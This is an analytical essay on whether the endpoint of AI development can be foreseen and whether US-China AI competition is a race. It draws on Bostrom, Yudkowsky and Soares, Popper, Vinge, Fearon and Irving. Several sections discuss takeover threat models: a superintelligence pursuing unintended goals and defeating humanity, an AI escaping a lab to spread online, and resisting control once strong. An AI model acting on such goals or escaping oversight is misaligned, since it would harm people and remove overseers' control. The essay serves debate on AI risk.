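# Whether the endpoint of AI development can be foreseen, and whether AI competition is a race

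## What counts as an endpoint and what makes a competition a race

The United States and China, along with companies based in both, compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Politicians, executives and journalists usually call this competition a race. A race has a finish line and a winner, but people who follow AI closely disagree about whether this competition has either, what a winner would get, and whether anyone could know this in advance. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but a good part of it arises because people use the words "endpoint" and "race" to mean different things.

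### Threshold, ceiling and settlement

The "endpoint" of AI development can mean a threshold, a ceiling or a settlement. A threshold is a level of capability that people name in advance and AI later passes. A ceiling is a level that AI capability never exceeds. A settlement is a lasting arrangement of the world after advanced AI, such as one dominant power, coexistence among several, or human extinction.

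Chess shows that passing a threshold is different from settling a competition or reaching the limit of possible skill. For decades programmers aimed to beat the world champion, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue did so by defeating Garry Kasparov. This settled very little, since other people's programs soon overtook IBM's and humans went on playing chess. Chess also has a ceiling, because it has a finite number of positions and so each side has a best way to play that can't be improved. But nobody has computed it, so nobody can tell how far below perfect play the best programs are.

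For AI as a whole, the threshold people name most often is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Above it comes superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Neither threshold is sharply defined. In *Beyond the Space Race*, the former US diplomat Max Scott points out that researchers have no agreed definition of AGI, and he suspects that it will arrive gradually. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a survey of expert statements, gives a wide range for superintelligence, from AI that surpasses the brightest human minds to AI that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity. Crossing a threshold also might not settle the competition. If one company reached AGI in March and three rivals reached it by June, all four would have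 crossed the threshold and could still be competing.

Whether a threshold leads to a settlement depends largely on two ideas. Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. People who expect it think progress would accelerate sharply once human researchers stopped being the bottleneck. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, for instance by forcing them to shut down their own AI programs. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls one possible result a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy.

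Self-improvement does not automatically lead to dominance, because a developer's lead in capability can grow while its lead in time stays the same. Suppose two developers each double the capability of their AI every seven months, and one started seven months earlier. The leader is always twice as capable, and the absolute gap doubles every seven months, but the follower stays seven months behind. The time lag also stays constant on any other curve that both developers follow, however steep. A steeper curve lets the leader do more in those seven months. A short lead therefore becomes permanent only if the leader uses the interval to stop the follower, or if being ahead makes the leader improve faster than the follower does at the same stage.

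A settlement could also arrive without anyone noticing a threshold. In one of the routes to human disempowerment that Amadori and colleagues collect, people gradually cede control as AI systems replace them in economic, political and social functions. A settlement doesn't require a ceiling on AI capability either, because one power could dominate the rest while its AI kept improving.

### Foreseeing the path and foreseeing where it leads

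The trajectory of AI is how fast its capability rises and in what order abilities arrive. A forecaster can predict the trajectory correctly without knowing the endpoint. In 2025 the research group METR estimated that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete on their own was doubling about every seven months. If that rate held for five years, the tasks would become roughly 380 times longer. Nobody can infer a ceiling from that figure, still less a settlement. A forecaster can also know the endpoint without knowing the trajectory, just as someone who drops a marble into a bowl knows where it will come to rest but can't predict its path.

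Expert opinion on AI divides in a way that makes the separation plain. Amadori and colleagues sort it into three doctrines:

- **Dominance:** the first actor to develop sufficiently advanced AI gains overwhelming power over all others.
- **Extinction:** humanity loses control of superintelligence and dies out or is left permanently without power.
- **Replacement:** AI takes over much of the work humans do, without overturning the economic or geopolitical order.

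Holders of the dominance and extinction doctrines largely agree about how fast and how far AI will develop. They expect opposite outcomes because they disagree about whether the people operating a superintelligence could keep it under control, and better forecasts of AI progress would not resolve that disagreement. Replacement is a looser family of views, and its holders generally expect slower progress and a milder outcome. Amadori and colleagues concede that the boundaries between the doctrines are blurry and that many experts hedge across them.

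### The US government's "super intelligence"

"Superintelligence" has had a second, official meaning since 29 September 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". According to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, SI in the order covers what US law already defined as AI, namely machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives that humans set. That definition includes spam filters. Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep the old wording. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. Trump had already proposed the name at the United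 Nations a week before signing, so "super intelligence" in some official remarks from before the order may also just mean AI.

The narrow sense is still used alongside the new one, sometimes in the same political argument. Six days before the order, ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reported on a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban AI that far exceeds human ability. Under the order's definition, a ban on super intelligence would also cover the spam filter.

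Federal agencies have not switched terms consistently either. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found a State Department page that presents an initiative on AI supply chains as its flagship effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times further down. Spelling helps a little in telling the two meanings apart, since the industry typically writes "superintelligence" and the order writes "Super Intelligence", but news reports mix the forms. When the White House heads a page *Lead the World in SI*, it means leadership in AI generally. A reader who takes the heading to declare a race to superintelligence is assuming an endpoint that the White House did not set.

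### The parts of a race

A race in the ordinary sense has contestants, a shared course, a finish line, a prize for finishing first, and a penalty for losing. People who call AI competition a race often cite a historical precedent. When Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a federal program to speed up science with AI, Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis' to Accelerate AI Science and Research* (2025) described it as an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. The other usual comparisons are the Moon landing and the Cold War nuclear build-up, but all three precedents lacked at least one of these features of a race.

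The bomb project had a clear finish line, a working bomb, and the fear was that Hitler would get one first. By the end, though, it had no opponent. Germany never mounted an effort on a comparable scale, and Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* notes that Germany surrendered well before the United States revealed or used the weapon. Fear of a rival had been enough to start the project, but work continued after Germany's defeat, and the first test came about ten weeks after the surrender.

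The race to the Moon had two contestants and a publicly visible finish line. According to Scott, such milestones gave the space race closure and public validation. Losing did not do the Soviet Union great harm, since it remained a superpower for another two decades. The prize did not last either. Axios notes that both countries then retreated from further human exploration of space for decades. The finish line was also partly a matter of choice. The Soviet Union had already put the first satellite and the first person into orbit, so it would have won a race to orbit.

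In the nuclear build-up, the United States and the Soviet Union could measure their progress by counting warheads and missiles. Falling far behind looked potentially fatal. But there was no finish line, because no number of warheads would have made either side the winner. The only prize, if it counts as one, was not being attacked. Axios calls the result a decades-long stalemate that more than once brought the planet to the brink of catastrophe.

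AI plainly has contestants, so most of the argument is about whether they share a course and a goal. James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, doubts that there is a shared course. Battleships and missiles could be counted, he argues, but there are so many AI statistics, and so little agreement on which ones matter, that a careful selection can support any story. This makes it hard to say who is ahead, but it is a weaker reason to deny that there is a race. During the Second World War, the Americans had little idea how close German physicists were to an atomic bomb, but there was still a finish line. Axios raises a deeper objection, which is that the goal is unclear. Everyone understands "put a man on the Moon", but no two companies or experts mean the same thing by AI that is "smarter" than people.

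### Sprints, marathons, arms races and infinite games

People who reject the word "race" often replace it with another metaphor that has its own assumptions. A sprint's finish line is so close that a small early lead decides the result, while a marathon's is so far away that stamina matters more than a fast start. In AI, stamina would mean things like electricity, trained people and paying customers. Calling AI competition a marathon therefore still assumes that it has an endpoint, but a distant one.

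In an arms race, one side builds weapons and the others respond with matching efforts. Lewis traces the idea from the naval rivalry between Britain and its European competitors in the late nineteenth century, through German rearmament in the 1930s, to the nuclear age. He thinks it fits AI poorly because AI is software, built mostly by private firms for profit. He objects more to "arms" than to "race", since he accepts that the United States and China are competing. His objection also depends on AI not turning quickly into military power. Proponents of the dominance doctrine expect that it will, for example through cyberattacks that could disable an enemy's ability to retaliate or through massive drone swarms.

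"Infinite game" comes from the religious scholar James Carse (1986), whose book *Finite and Infinite Games* distinguishes finite games, which people play to win, from infinite games, which they play to keep the play going. (Game theorists use "finite game" differently, to mean a game that ends after finitely many moves.) For Carse, a finite game is over when the players agree on who has won, and nothing else is strictly required, not even a referee. AI companies would struggle to agree on a winner because there is no shared definition of AGI. If one company announced that it had reached AGI, its rivals could disagree.

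The players in an infinite game, as Carse defines it, aim to prevent anyone from winning and to bring in as many people as possible, and they change the rules whenever somebody's victory threatens to end the play. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, calls AI an "infinite race", but a race that never ends is still not an infinite game in Carse's sense, because the runners want to be in front and the leader has little reason to change the rules for those behind. The nuclear rivals came nearer to Carse's idea in 1972, when they agreed by treaty to limit missile defenses that might have let one side strike without fear of retaliation. Carse also insists that players play freely, writing that "Whoever must play, cannot play." By that standard, a company that builds AI only because its rivals would otherwise get there first does not count as a player.

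AI competition can be described in three ways. The first is as a race with a finish line, in which whoever first reaches some threshold gains an advantage that the others cannot undo. The second is as a contest without a finish line, in which the leader passes thresholds but rivals catch up, and success means staying near the front and putting the technology to use. The third is as a race that everyone could lose, because the contestants may build AI that none of them can control, or go to war over who builds it.

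## Arguments over whether the endpoint can be foreseen

Anyone who adopts one of these three descriptions is also making a forecast. Even saying there is no finish line means predicting that no threshold will settle the competition. So it matters a lot whether anyone can make such predictions.

The technology commentator M.G. Siegler (2026) argues in *AI's "No Fate" Future* that nobody can foresee the endpoint. He thinks the AI researchers who expect their work to kill everyone might be right, and so might the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who dismisses that fear, but neither side knows. Bostrom (2009) had already argued against such blanket skepticism in *The Future of Humanity*. He wrote that predictability comes in degrees, and that a person who can rule out even one scenario, or has grounds for thinking one outcome more likely than another, already knows something about the future. His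 argument leaves open which features of the endpoint people can foresee, and how well.

### Bostrom's completion conjecture

Bostrom argues that the distant future can be easier to predict than the near future. For example, it may be impossible to guess where a traveler is an hour after she sets out, but predictable that she will have arrived after five. The example works because she has chosen a destination and will correct her course if she strays. Technology has no chosen destination, so Bostrom needs another reason to expect research to end up anywhere in particular.

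His reason is what he calls the technological completion conjecture. He proposes that if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some technology could give them within the laws of physics and material constraints. On this view, the short-term choices of funders and researchers affect when a capability arrives but not whether it does. If they neglect one line of research, somebody will reach the same capability by an indirect route, or general progress will make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. For example, the first sequencing of a human genome took an international project thirteen years. Two decades later a single laboratory could sequence one in a day, so a country that had ignored genetics until then could still have obtained nearly all of the capability.

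Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach with any amount of effort. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though other research continues, as would happen under a permanent worldwide ban on superintelligence alone. Human reproductive cloning may be a small precedent for the second case. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, many countries then banned the cloning of people, and nobody has credibly shown a cloned child since. But the conjecture is about what happens eventually, and only thirty years have passed.

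A person can also accept the conjecture but doubt that its condition will be met. War or the collapse of civilization could end research before it is complete, and so could human extinction, unless machines carried on the work.

The conjecture applies to AI more capable than humans only if such AI is physically possible. Human brains show that matter can think at the human level, and few people argue that physics forbids anything better, though how much better is disputed. Bostrom prefers to identify possible technologies through what the engineer Eric Drexler calls "theoretical applied science", which uses established physics and computer simulation to derive the properties of systems that nobody can yet build. This method suits machines whose design an engineer can write down, such as a larger rocket. Nobody has a design for a superintelligence, so the argument that one is possible is more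 general.

If all this is right, the conjecture predicts that thresholds will be crossed. Someone will build AGI, and then superintelligence, if development continues and both are possible. The conjecture also implies that technology has a final state, in which people have obtained every obtainable capability, but not how advanced that state would be. It does not predict a settlement, as Bostrom points out, because people who have a capability may use it in different ways or not use it. What happens depends on the order in which technologies arrive, on laws and cultures, on individual choices and on chance. His paper keeps four families of long-run scenario open: extinction, repeated collapse and recovery, a plateau, and a "posthuman" condition.

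The conjecture also does not predict when anyone will reach the endpoint or who will get there first. A government deciding how much to spend on AI this year needs to know whether "eventually" means two years or two hundred, and whether a country would lose anything by arriving second.

### Easy calls and hard calls

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think they can foresee the endpoint of AI development. MIRI is a nonprofit that began warning about superintelligence long before today's AI companies existed. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they separate "easy calls" about the future from "hard calls" and summarize the difference as "Pathways are harder to predict than endpoints."

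Their examples, which Quirk quotes at length in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, are a lottery ticket and an ice cube. You can predict that your ticket will lose tomorrow without knowing which numbers will come up. You can also predict that an ice cube dropped into hot water will melt, without being able to calculate where each molecule will be ten minutes later. In both cases, the uncertainty about details makes the outcome predictable, because nearly all the possibilities lead to the same result. A lottery draw can go hundreds of millions of ways, and you lose in all but one. The molecules can arrange themselves in an enormous number of ways, and almost none of those arrangements include ice. The former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an easy call as one about the equilibrium that a system settles into whichever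 path it takes.

Yudkowsky and Soares treat many questions as hard calls, and don't claim to know when superintelligence will arrive, whether it will grow out of today's language models or need a new approach, or by what steps it would defeat humanity. In *The Problem*, a separate statement of MIRI's position, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) did not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, but said they would be only "moderately surprised" if it were still two decades away.

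Quirk searched the book for the phrase "easy call" and listed the claims he found. One, which closely resembles Bostrom's conjecture, is that if something looks possible according to the laws of physics, somebody will eventually do it. Others are historical, such as Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a person in 2006 could have foreseen that a superintelligence would be able to predict how certain well-chosen proteins fold. By 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold was predicting protein structures with great accuracy, and it was nothing like a superintelligence. The capability was an easy call, but a forecaster who expected it to come from a superintelligence would have been wrong about how it would be achieved.

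The list also includes a prediction that would have been wrong. When an airliner broke up about ten kilometers above Czechoslovakia in 1972, it would have been easy to predict that everyone aboard would die, but a flight attendant, Vesna Vulović, survived. Yudkowsky and Soares bring her up themselves, as a reason for hope.

### From melting ice to extinction

As their book's title suggests, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, everyone will die. Adler breaks their case into three claims. The first is that the AI will end up with goals its developers did not intend. The second is that it will achieve those goals best in a world without thriving humans, because people use resources it could use and might build a rival to it. The third is that it will be capable enough to get its way, whatever precautions people have taken.

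The argument about goals works like the argument about ice. Nobody can say which strange goals a superintelligence will have, but Yudkowsky and Soares think that for almost any goal, the best use of the Earth's matter and energy would leave no room for people. They conclude that humanity's fate can be predicted with near-certainty without knowing the goal.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that only some aspects of AI are predictable. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book, describes an AI trained to predict the next frame from a webcam pointed at the sky. Any system that becomes good at this will predict blue, grey or black, and never plaid, whatever technology its builders chose. Predictions converge because they are corrected against the actual sky. Nothing similar corrects an AI's goals, so Yudkowsky and Soares expect developers to miss the goals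 they aim for.

The comparison is weak because nobody knows how to count the goals an AI might have, whereas physicists know how to count the arrangements of molecules in a glass of water, and people have watched many ice cubes melt. Even a count of all possible goals wouldn't show which ones an AI is likely to have, because developers don't pick a goal at random. They train AI on human writing and reward it for particular behavior, which makes some goals much more likely than others. Which goals those are is an empirical question about training. If training reliably produced goals close to the intended ones, it wouldn't matter that most conceivable goals are lethal.

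Yudkowsky and Soares reply that training does not instill goals that precisely. Evolution "trained" humans to seek energy-rich food, and humans ended up preferring ice cream to anything their ancestors ate. An alien observing those ancestors could hardly have guessed it. Quirk mostly accepts this, but he points out that the analogy depends on AI growing smarter and inventing new options for itself, as humans invented ice cream, and he doesn't think the book establishes that it will. The example also partly supports the opposite view, because evolution gave people a strong attachment to their children too. The analogy is good evidence that some unintended goals will appear, but weaker evidence that none of the intended ones will survive.

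Someone who gives each of Adler's three claims a 90 percent chance, given the ones before it, should put the chance of extinction at about 73 percent. At 80 percent each, the result is about 51 percent, so a person can be fairly confident in each claim and still be unsure of the conclusion. The claim about capability is easier to satisfy than any single scenario suggests, because a superintelligence would need only one successful route to victory. If there were ten independent routes, each with a 20 percent chance of working, at least one would work about 89 percent of the time. Quirk makes this point without numbers, and warns that readers who find a flaw in one scenario may think they have answered the whole argument. But the number of routes does not make the claims about goals more likely, and the argument depends at least as much on those.

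Careful readers also disagree about which step is weak. Quirk agrees that artificial minds will greatly exceed human ones and could defeat humanity, but is less convinced that they would choose to, or that they would fail to serve their makers. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Adler mentions, fully expects an AI to escape from a laboratory someday and spread across the internet like a virus. Lee doubts that it could then do harm on the scale of extinction, the part Quirk finds strong. Kraus (2025) gives his verdict in his title, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) found the book better than he had expected, but still describes himself as "far too uncertain" to argue for any position on the risk.

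Nobody disagrees in this way about whether ice cubes melt. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a call is easy only once someone finds the right way to look at it, and that these readers haven't yet. If so, an outsider can't tell an easy call from a hard one that some people feel sure of.

So the inference from melting ice to extinction holds only in part. The predictions that AI will pass human ability if development continues, and that something far more capable than humanity would be a very dangerous enemy, are of a kind that has come true before. The claim that it would become an enemy, or would treat people as raw material, is a theory about how training shapes goals. The theory may be correct, but it isn't an easy call. Adler and Quirk both think this hardly matters for policy, Adler because even a 1 or 2 percent chance of killing everyone is far too high to tolerate. They may well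 be right about the policy, but a risk can be intolerable even when nobody can foresee how things will end.

### Popper on predicting knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that he could show, by logic alone, that nobody can foretell the course of history. His target in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) was the belief that social science can discover where history is going, as many Marxists claimed to have done. He compressed the argument into a few steps in the book's preface:

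1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

The first premise is hard to deny, especially in the case of AI. Popper remarked that even people who regard ideas as by-products of material conditions have to accept it.

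Popper meant the second premise as a point of logic, which is stronger than the observation that experts are often wrong. If people could know today what they will discover only tomorrow, they would have discovered it today. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated this with a Stone Age conversation in which one person predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years, and the other asks what a wheel is. The first person has to invent the wheel to explain it, so the prediction fails. Popper also argued that no predictor, including a calculating machine, can work out its own future results in advance. A machine would have to do next year's work to find out what it would conclude next year. Better AI forecasters would therefore not escape the problem, since their own discoveries would be part of the history they were trying to predict.

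Experts' mistakes do fit the premise. The essay *Overconfident Pessimism* collects several, including one by the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 dismissed power from the atom as "moonshine". Eighteen years later a reactor was generating electricity. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years, and two years later the brothers flew. These men were among the best placed to know, but they were missing insights that nobody had yet had.

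But people can foresee a capability before anyone has made the discoveries it depends on. Wright doubted when flight would come, but for most of the time he did not doubt that it would, or he would not have been building gliders. H. G. Wells put atomic bombs into a novel in 1914, eighteen years before the discovery of the neutron, which makes them work. He knew from the study of radium that atoms hold a great deal of energy, and he supposed that people would learn to release it. MacIntyre's wheel is a special case because describing a wheel comes close to inventing one, whereas describing a machine that outthinks people does not get anyone closer to building it.

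The general form of this reply is that one can bound an outcome without predicting the discoveries that lead to it. A bound can come from physics. A forecaster who knows nothing else about the inventions of the next thousand years can still rule out any that would produce energy from nothing. A bound can also come from the fact that many different discoveries would serve the same purpose. For decades, chipmakers planned for the number of transistors on a chip to double regularly, years before their engineers had found the methods for the next doublings.

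That last example is also where Popper has the stronger argument. He distinguished laws from trends, and warned that a trend may last for centuries and then change within a decade. Conservation of energy is a law, whereas the doubling of transistors was a trend. Bostrom grants something similar about technological development in general. An observer who sees history moving in one direction still has to ask whether all of history moves that way or only the period observed. So the bounds that matter most for AI are less secure than the bound on perpetual motion.

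Popper wrote that his argument applies only as far as the growth of knowledge influences events, and that it leaves room for predictions about what would happen under stated conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares predict what would happen if someone built superintelligence with anything like today's methods, so Popper's argument doesn't refute them. But their condition holds methods roughly fixed, and how methods will change depends on the growth of knowledge, which Popper said nobody can foresee. Whether researchers will discover a reliable way to give an AI the goals they intend before anyone builds a superintelligence is a question about that growth.

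Popper's argument is therefore strongest against forecasts of the trajectory, and of any settlement that depends on a discovery not yet made. It is weakest against forecasts that people will pass some threshold, since people can name a threshold without knowing how to reach it. A forecaster can use physics to set a ceiling on what AI will ever do, but not to predict how close to it human or machine ingenuity will get.

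### Vinge's wall and the chess reply

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, argued that people cannot foresee what will follow the creation of superhuman intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) he predicted that people would have the technological means to create such an intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon after. He called the event a singularity because people's models of the world would stop working there. A forecaster can think through what a mind will do only if the forecaster can think at least as well as that mind. According to Vinge, science fiction writers noticed the problem first, because their attempts to extrapolate from technology kept running into "an opaque wall across the future".

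Vinge was much more confident about dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought he could predict roughly when AI would cross the threshold but not what would happen afterward. Yudkowsky and Soares believe almost the reverse, that the aftermath is easy to predict but the date is hard.

Chess provides a good reply to Vinge's view that we can't foresee what happens after machines surpass human intelligence. You can't predict the moves of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, because if you could, you would play as well as it does. But you can predict that it will beat you. Greater intelligence makes an opponent's moves harder to predict, but it also makes you surer that the opponent will win. Vinge himself had made a similar kind of prediction when he wrote that a superhuman machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans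 are the tools of rabbits.

The chess reply shows that Vinge's inference fails as it stands, because we can know how things will turn out without knowing what a smarter mind will do. But the reply depends on facts about chess that may not hold elsewhere. Chess leaves room for skill, whereas in tic-tac-toe any careful adult can force a draw, and a superintelligence would do no better. *The Power of Intelligence* uses this example to argue that some tasks leave no room to improve on human ability, and that even unlimited thinking power would leave certain things unpredictable, including what a human brain will do. The starting position also matters. Stockfish can't checkmate anyone with only its king, and a superintelligence that started out on computers that people own and power might also lack the resources to win, at least for a while.

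More important, everyone knows that Stockfish is trying to win, because programmers gave it that goal. If you played a superhuman player whose goal you didn't know, you could be confident that it would achieve its goal and still have no idea how the game would end. It might want to win, to lose gracefully, or to prolong the game. The chess reply therefore supports the claim that a superintelligence would achieve its goals. Forecasting what would happen to people also requires knowing what those goals are, or showing that almost any goals would have the same effect on humanity. Either way, the forecast depends on the disputed claims about training.

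The reply also depends on one side being stronger. When Stockfish plays itself, most games end in a draw. If the United States and China each had a superintelligence of about the same ability, nobody could conclude from chess that either would win, or that they would fight at all. So the chess reply does support predicting a settled outcome, but only when there is a conflict, the goals are known and one side is clearly stronger.

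### Fearon on defining superintelligence

The political scientist James Fearon raised a more basic difficulty in a 2025 essay for the RAND Corporation, a research organization that advises the US government. He asked how anyone can "constructively define" something that, by hypothesis, people "cannot currently conceive of." If superintelligence has no definition, it can't serve as a threshold, and any forecast of the world after it has no definite subject. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) read Fearon as giving a reason to discount the threat.

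They answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare has turned out to be a real danger. The history of virus research also supports their point. In the 1890s, researchers found that the sap of diseased tobacco plants stayed infectious after passing through filters too fine for any known bacterium. The researchers didn't know what the infectious agent was, but they defined it by what it did and studied how it spread. It was not seen until 1939, with an electron microscope. Superintelligence is likewise defined by what an AI can do. The definition is unclear in borderline cases, but researchers can test an AI's performance without being able to imagine its thoughts.

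Fearon's point still holds against more ambitious forecasts, because we can define a superintelligence by its performance and still know little about what it would do with its ability. But both sides are a little inconsistent. Fearon also argues that countermeasures could stop a superintelligence from helping one country destroy another's nuclear weapons in a first strike, so he must think that some limits on what it could do can be foreseen. He can defend this as a limit set by physics and military engineering, but his opponents can appeal to limits of that kind too. Rendall and colleagues compare speculation on the same question to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them, which is very close to saying that superintelligence is inconceivable after all.

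One side treats the difficulty of conceiving of the endpoint as a reason for calm and the other treats it as a reason for alarm, but the difficulty alone supports neither. Many things that nobody could conceive of have happened, and presumably many more never will. The example of viruses comes from those that did. Rendall and colleagues also appeal to the many leading experts who have signed a warning about extinction, and to the size of the stakes, which they think would make it foolish to ignore the danger even for someone who considers it unlikely. They agree that how superintelligence would affect international relations is very hard to predict. They defend the threshold against Fearon, along with the possibility of a terrible settlement beyond it, but they do not forecast which settlement will come.

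### Choices not yet made

Popper, Vinge and Fearon all point to something forecasters don't know. Another argument is that there is nothing to know yet, because the outcome depends on decisions people haven't made. In an interview with the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving said that one could probably list fewer than ten people whose agreement would be enough to slow AI down, though he thought getting that agreement would be hard. If he is right, the comparison with ice fails for another reason. Ice is predictable because it contains so many molecules that their random motions average out, and ten people are too few for their individual decisions to do the same.

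The political scientist Allan Dafoe has given the best reason to think that such choices are less free than they look. "Technological determinism" is the idea that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Scholars mostly use the phrase as an accusation, but Dafoe defended part of the idea in his article "On Technological Determinism" (2015). He argued that determinists and their critics may both be right, at different scales. Historians who look closely see inventors, firms and governments choosing among designs, often for reasons unrelated to efficiency. Over long periods and large areas, many of the resulting differences disappear.

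Dafoe explains this by competition, in a theory he calls "military-economic adaptationism". Societies can choose how to organize themselves and which technologies to adopt, but some choices bring more wealth and military power than others. Societies that choose differently tend to lose wars or markets, or to copy the winners before that happens, even if nobody wants the result. Japan's rulers, for example, chose to keep most Westerners out and did so for more than two centuries. In 1853 American warships arrived that Japan could not match, and within a few decades a new government had built railways, factories and a modern navy. Several of the political decisions along the way could have gone otherwise, but the overall direction was harder to avoid, because a country within reach of industrial navies had few other ways to stay independent.

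Dafoe's mechanism gives a reason to expect that people will build the AI they are able to build, which Bostrom's conjecture does not. If AI brings great economic or military power, a government that holds back risks falling behind one that doesn't. This makes it more likely that somebody will cross the threshold. It also affects the trajectory, since the abilities that bring power will tend to be funded first. From this mechanism, one can infer that the survivors of a long competition will be those that adopted AI effectively, but not whether there will be one or several, or whether people will still be in charge.

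The mechanism also depends on how strong the competition is. Selection among societies is slow, takes many contests, and works best when there are many competitors who cannot coordinate. A handful of companies in two countries, facing a decision within a few years, might be able to agree on restraint even though dozens of rival states could not over two centuries. Anyone who says that competition makes superintelligence inevitable assumes that no such agreement will hold.

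Forecasts can change the competition they describe. Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", after the king whose parents brought about a prophecy by trying to avoid it. Rendall and colleagues suspect that China is not currently racing to superintelligence but may feel compelled to if the belief in a race takes hold, so predicting a race could help cause one. Yudkowsky and Soares hope their forecast of extinction will have the opposite effect, by persuading governments to stop AI development by treaty, which would leave the forecast untested.

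*We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late* (Irving, 2026) brings several of these arguments together. Irving worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, and is now chief scientist of Resolution, a new organization for research on controlling superintelligence. In the essay, which *TIME* published in October 2026, he puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent, and says that what people do over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome. He means the number as a rough estimate, which reflects several fundamental, unresolved debates about AI that he believes nobody will settle until it is too late to change course.

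Yudkowsky and Soares give a reason why experiments may not settle this dispute, as they do most scientific ones. Researchers can test their ideas for controlling AI only while the AI is too weak to resist them, but the ideas have to work the first time they are used on an AI strong enough to win. Irving also expects a change as models pass human ability, because people can usually judge and correct a model's work until then, but afterward increasingly depend on the models to judge. The decisive evidence about whether a superintelligence is safe would then come from building one. Irving largely shares Yudkowsky and Soares's picture of the testing problem, yet he arrives at about even odds and they arrive at near-certainty, because they disagree about how likely it is that methods which work on weaker AI will keep working.

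Giving extinction a fifty percent chance is a strong claim about the settlement, not a way of saying "I don't know". Someone who had no idea, and who divided the possibilities into one dominant power, coexistence and extinction, could as reasonably give extinction a third as a half. With a longer list, extinction would get even less. Irving bases his estimate on what AI will be able to do, what it will be motivated to do and how people will respond. Critics can dispute each of these, but he denies that anyone can resolve the dispute in time.

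Irving concludes that people have to act without waiting for an answer, and that the time to pause AI development is now. Siegler starts from the same admission of ignorance but offers it partly as comfort to readers frightened by confident predictions of doom. Ignorance alone isn't enough to choose between these responses, because even a policy for uncertain times depends on some forecast. Bostrom made this point against Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, two scholars of science policy who held that preparing for the future requires no accurate prediction, only a capacity to learn and institutions that can adapt. He replied that learning from experience helps only if one can correctly predict that the lessons will still apply. Irving's pause likewise depends on a conditional forecast, that a few more years of research would improve the odds enough to outweigh the harm from delay. Such a forecast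 is more modest than foreseeing the endpoint, and people can argue about it without agreeing on where AI leads.

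## The view that AI is a race with a finish line

Of the three descriptions of AI competition, the race with a finish line requires the most ambitious forecast. On this view, the first to cross some threshold could keep the others from ever catching up. Many people who talk about winning an AI race don't believe this, so it helps to check what goal each of them has in mind.

### Named and unnamed finish lines

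The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) says that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI and must win it, "just like we won the space race". Axios reported that President Trump said at an event to promote the plan that America had started the AI race and was "going to win it". A few months earlier, Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that the AI future would be won by building, not by hand-wringing about safety.

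None of them named a finish line. The closest the plan comes is its claim that whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set the world's standards and reap the benefits. But a country can lose that position, whereas it can't lose the distinction of having made the first Moon landing. Analysts at Georgetown University's CSET noted in *Trump's Plan for AI* that the plan deals mostly with near-term actions rather than a long-term vision. That focus is reasonable for planning power stations and data centers, but it leaves open what would count as winning.

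Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth came close to saying that there is no finish line. In his January 2026 AI strategy for the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, he wrote that military AI would be "a race for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins". He aimed to stay ahead, as countries did in the old naval rivalries. He ordered officials to get the newest commercial models to the forces within 30 days of public release, and he judged moving too slowly to be riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably act as people intend.

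The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* contains the clearest official statement of a finish line. All twelve members of the commission, which advises Congress, approved the report. Its first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It also recommended that the government give AI supplies a "DX rating", which obliges companies to fill those orders ahead of others.

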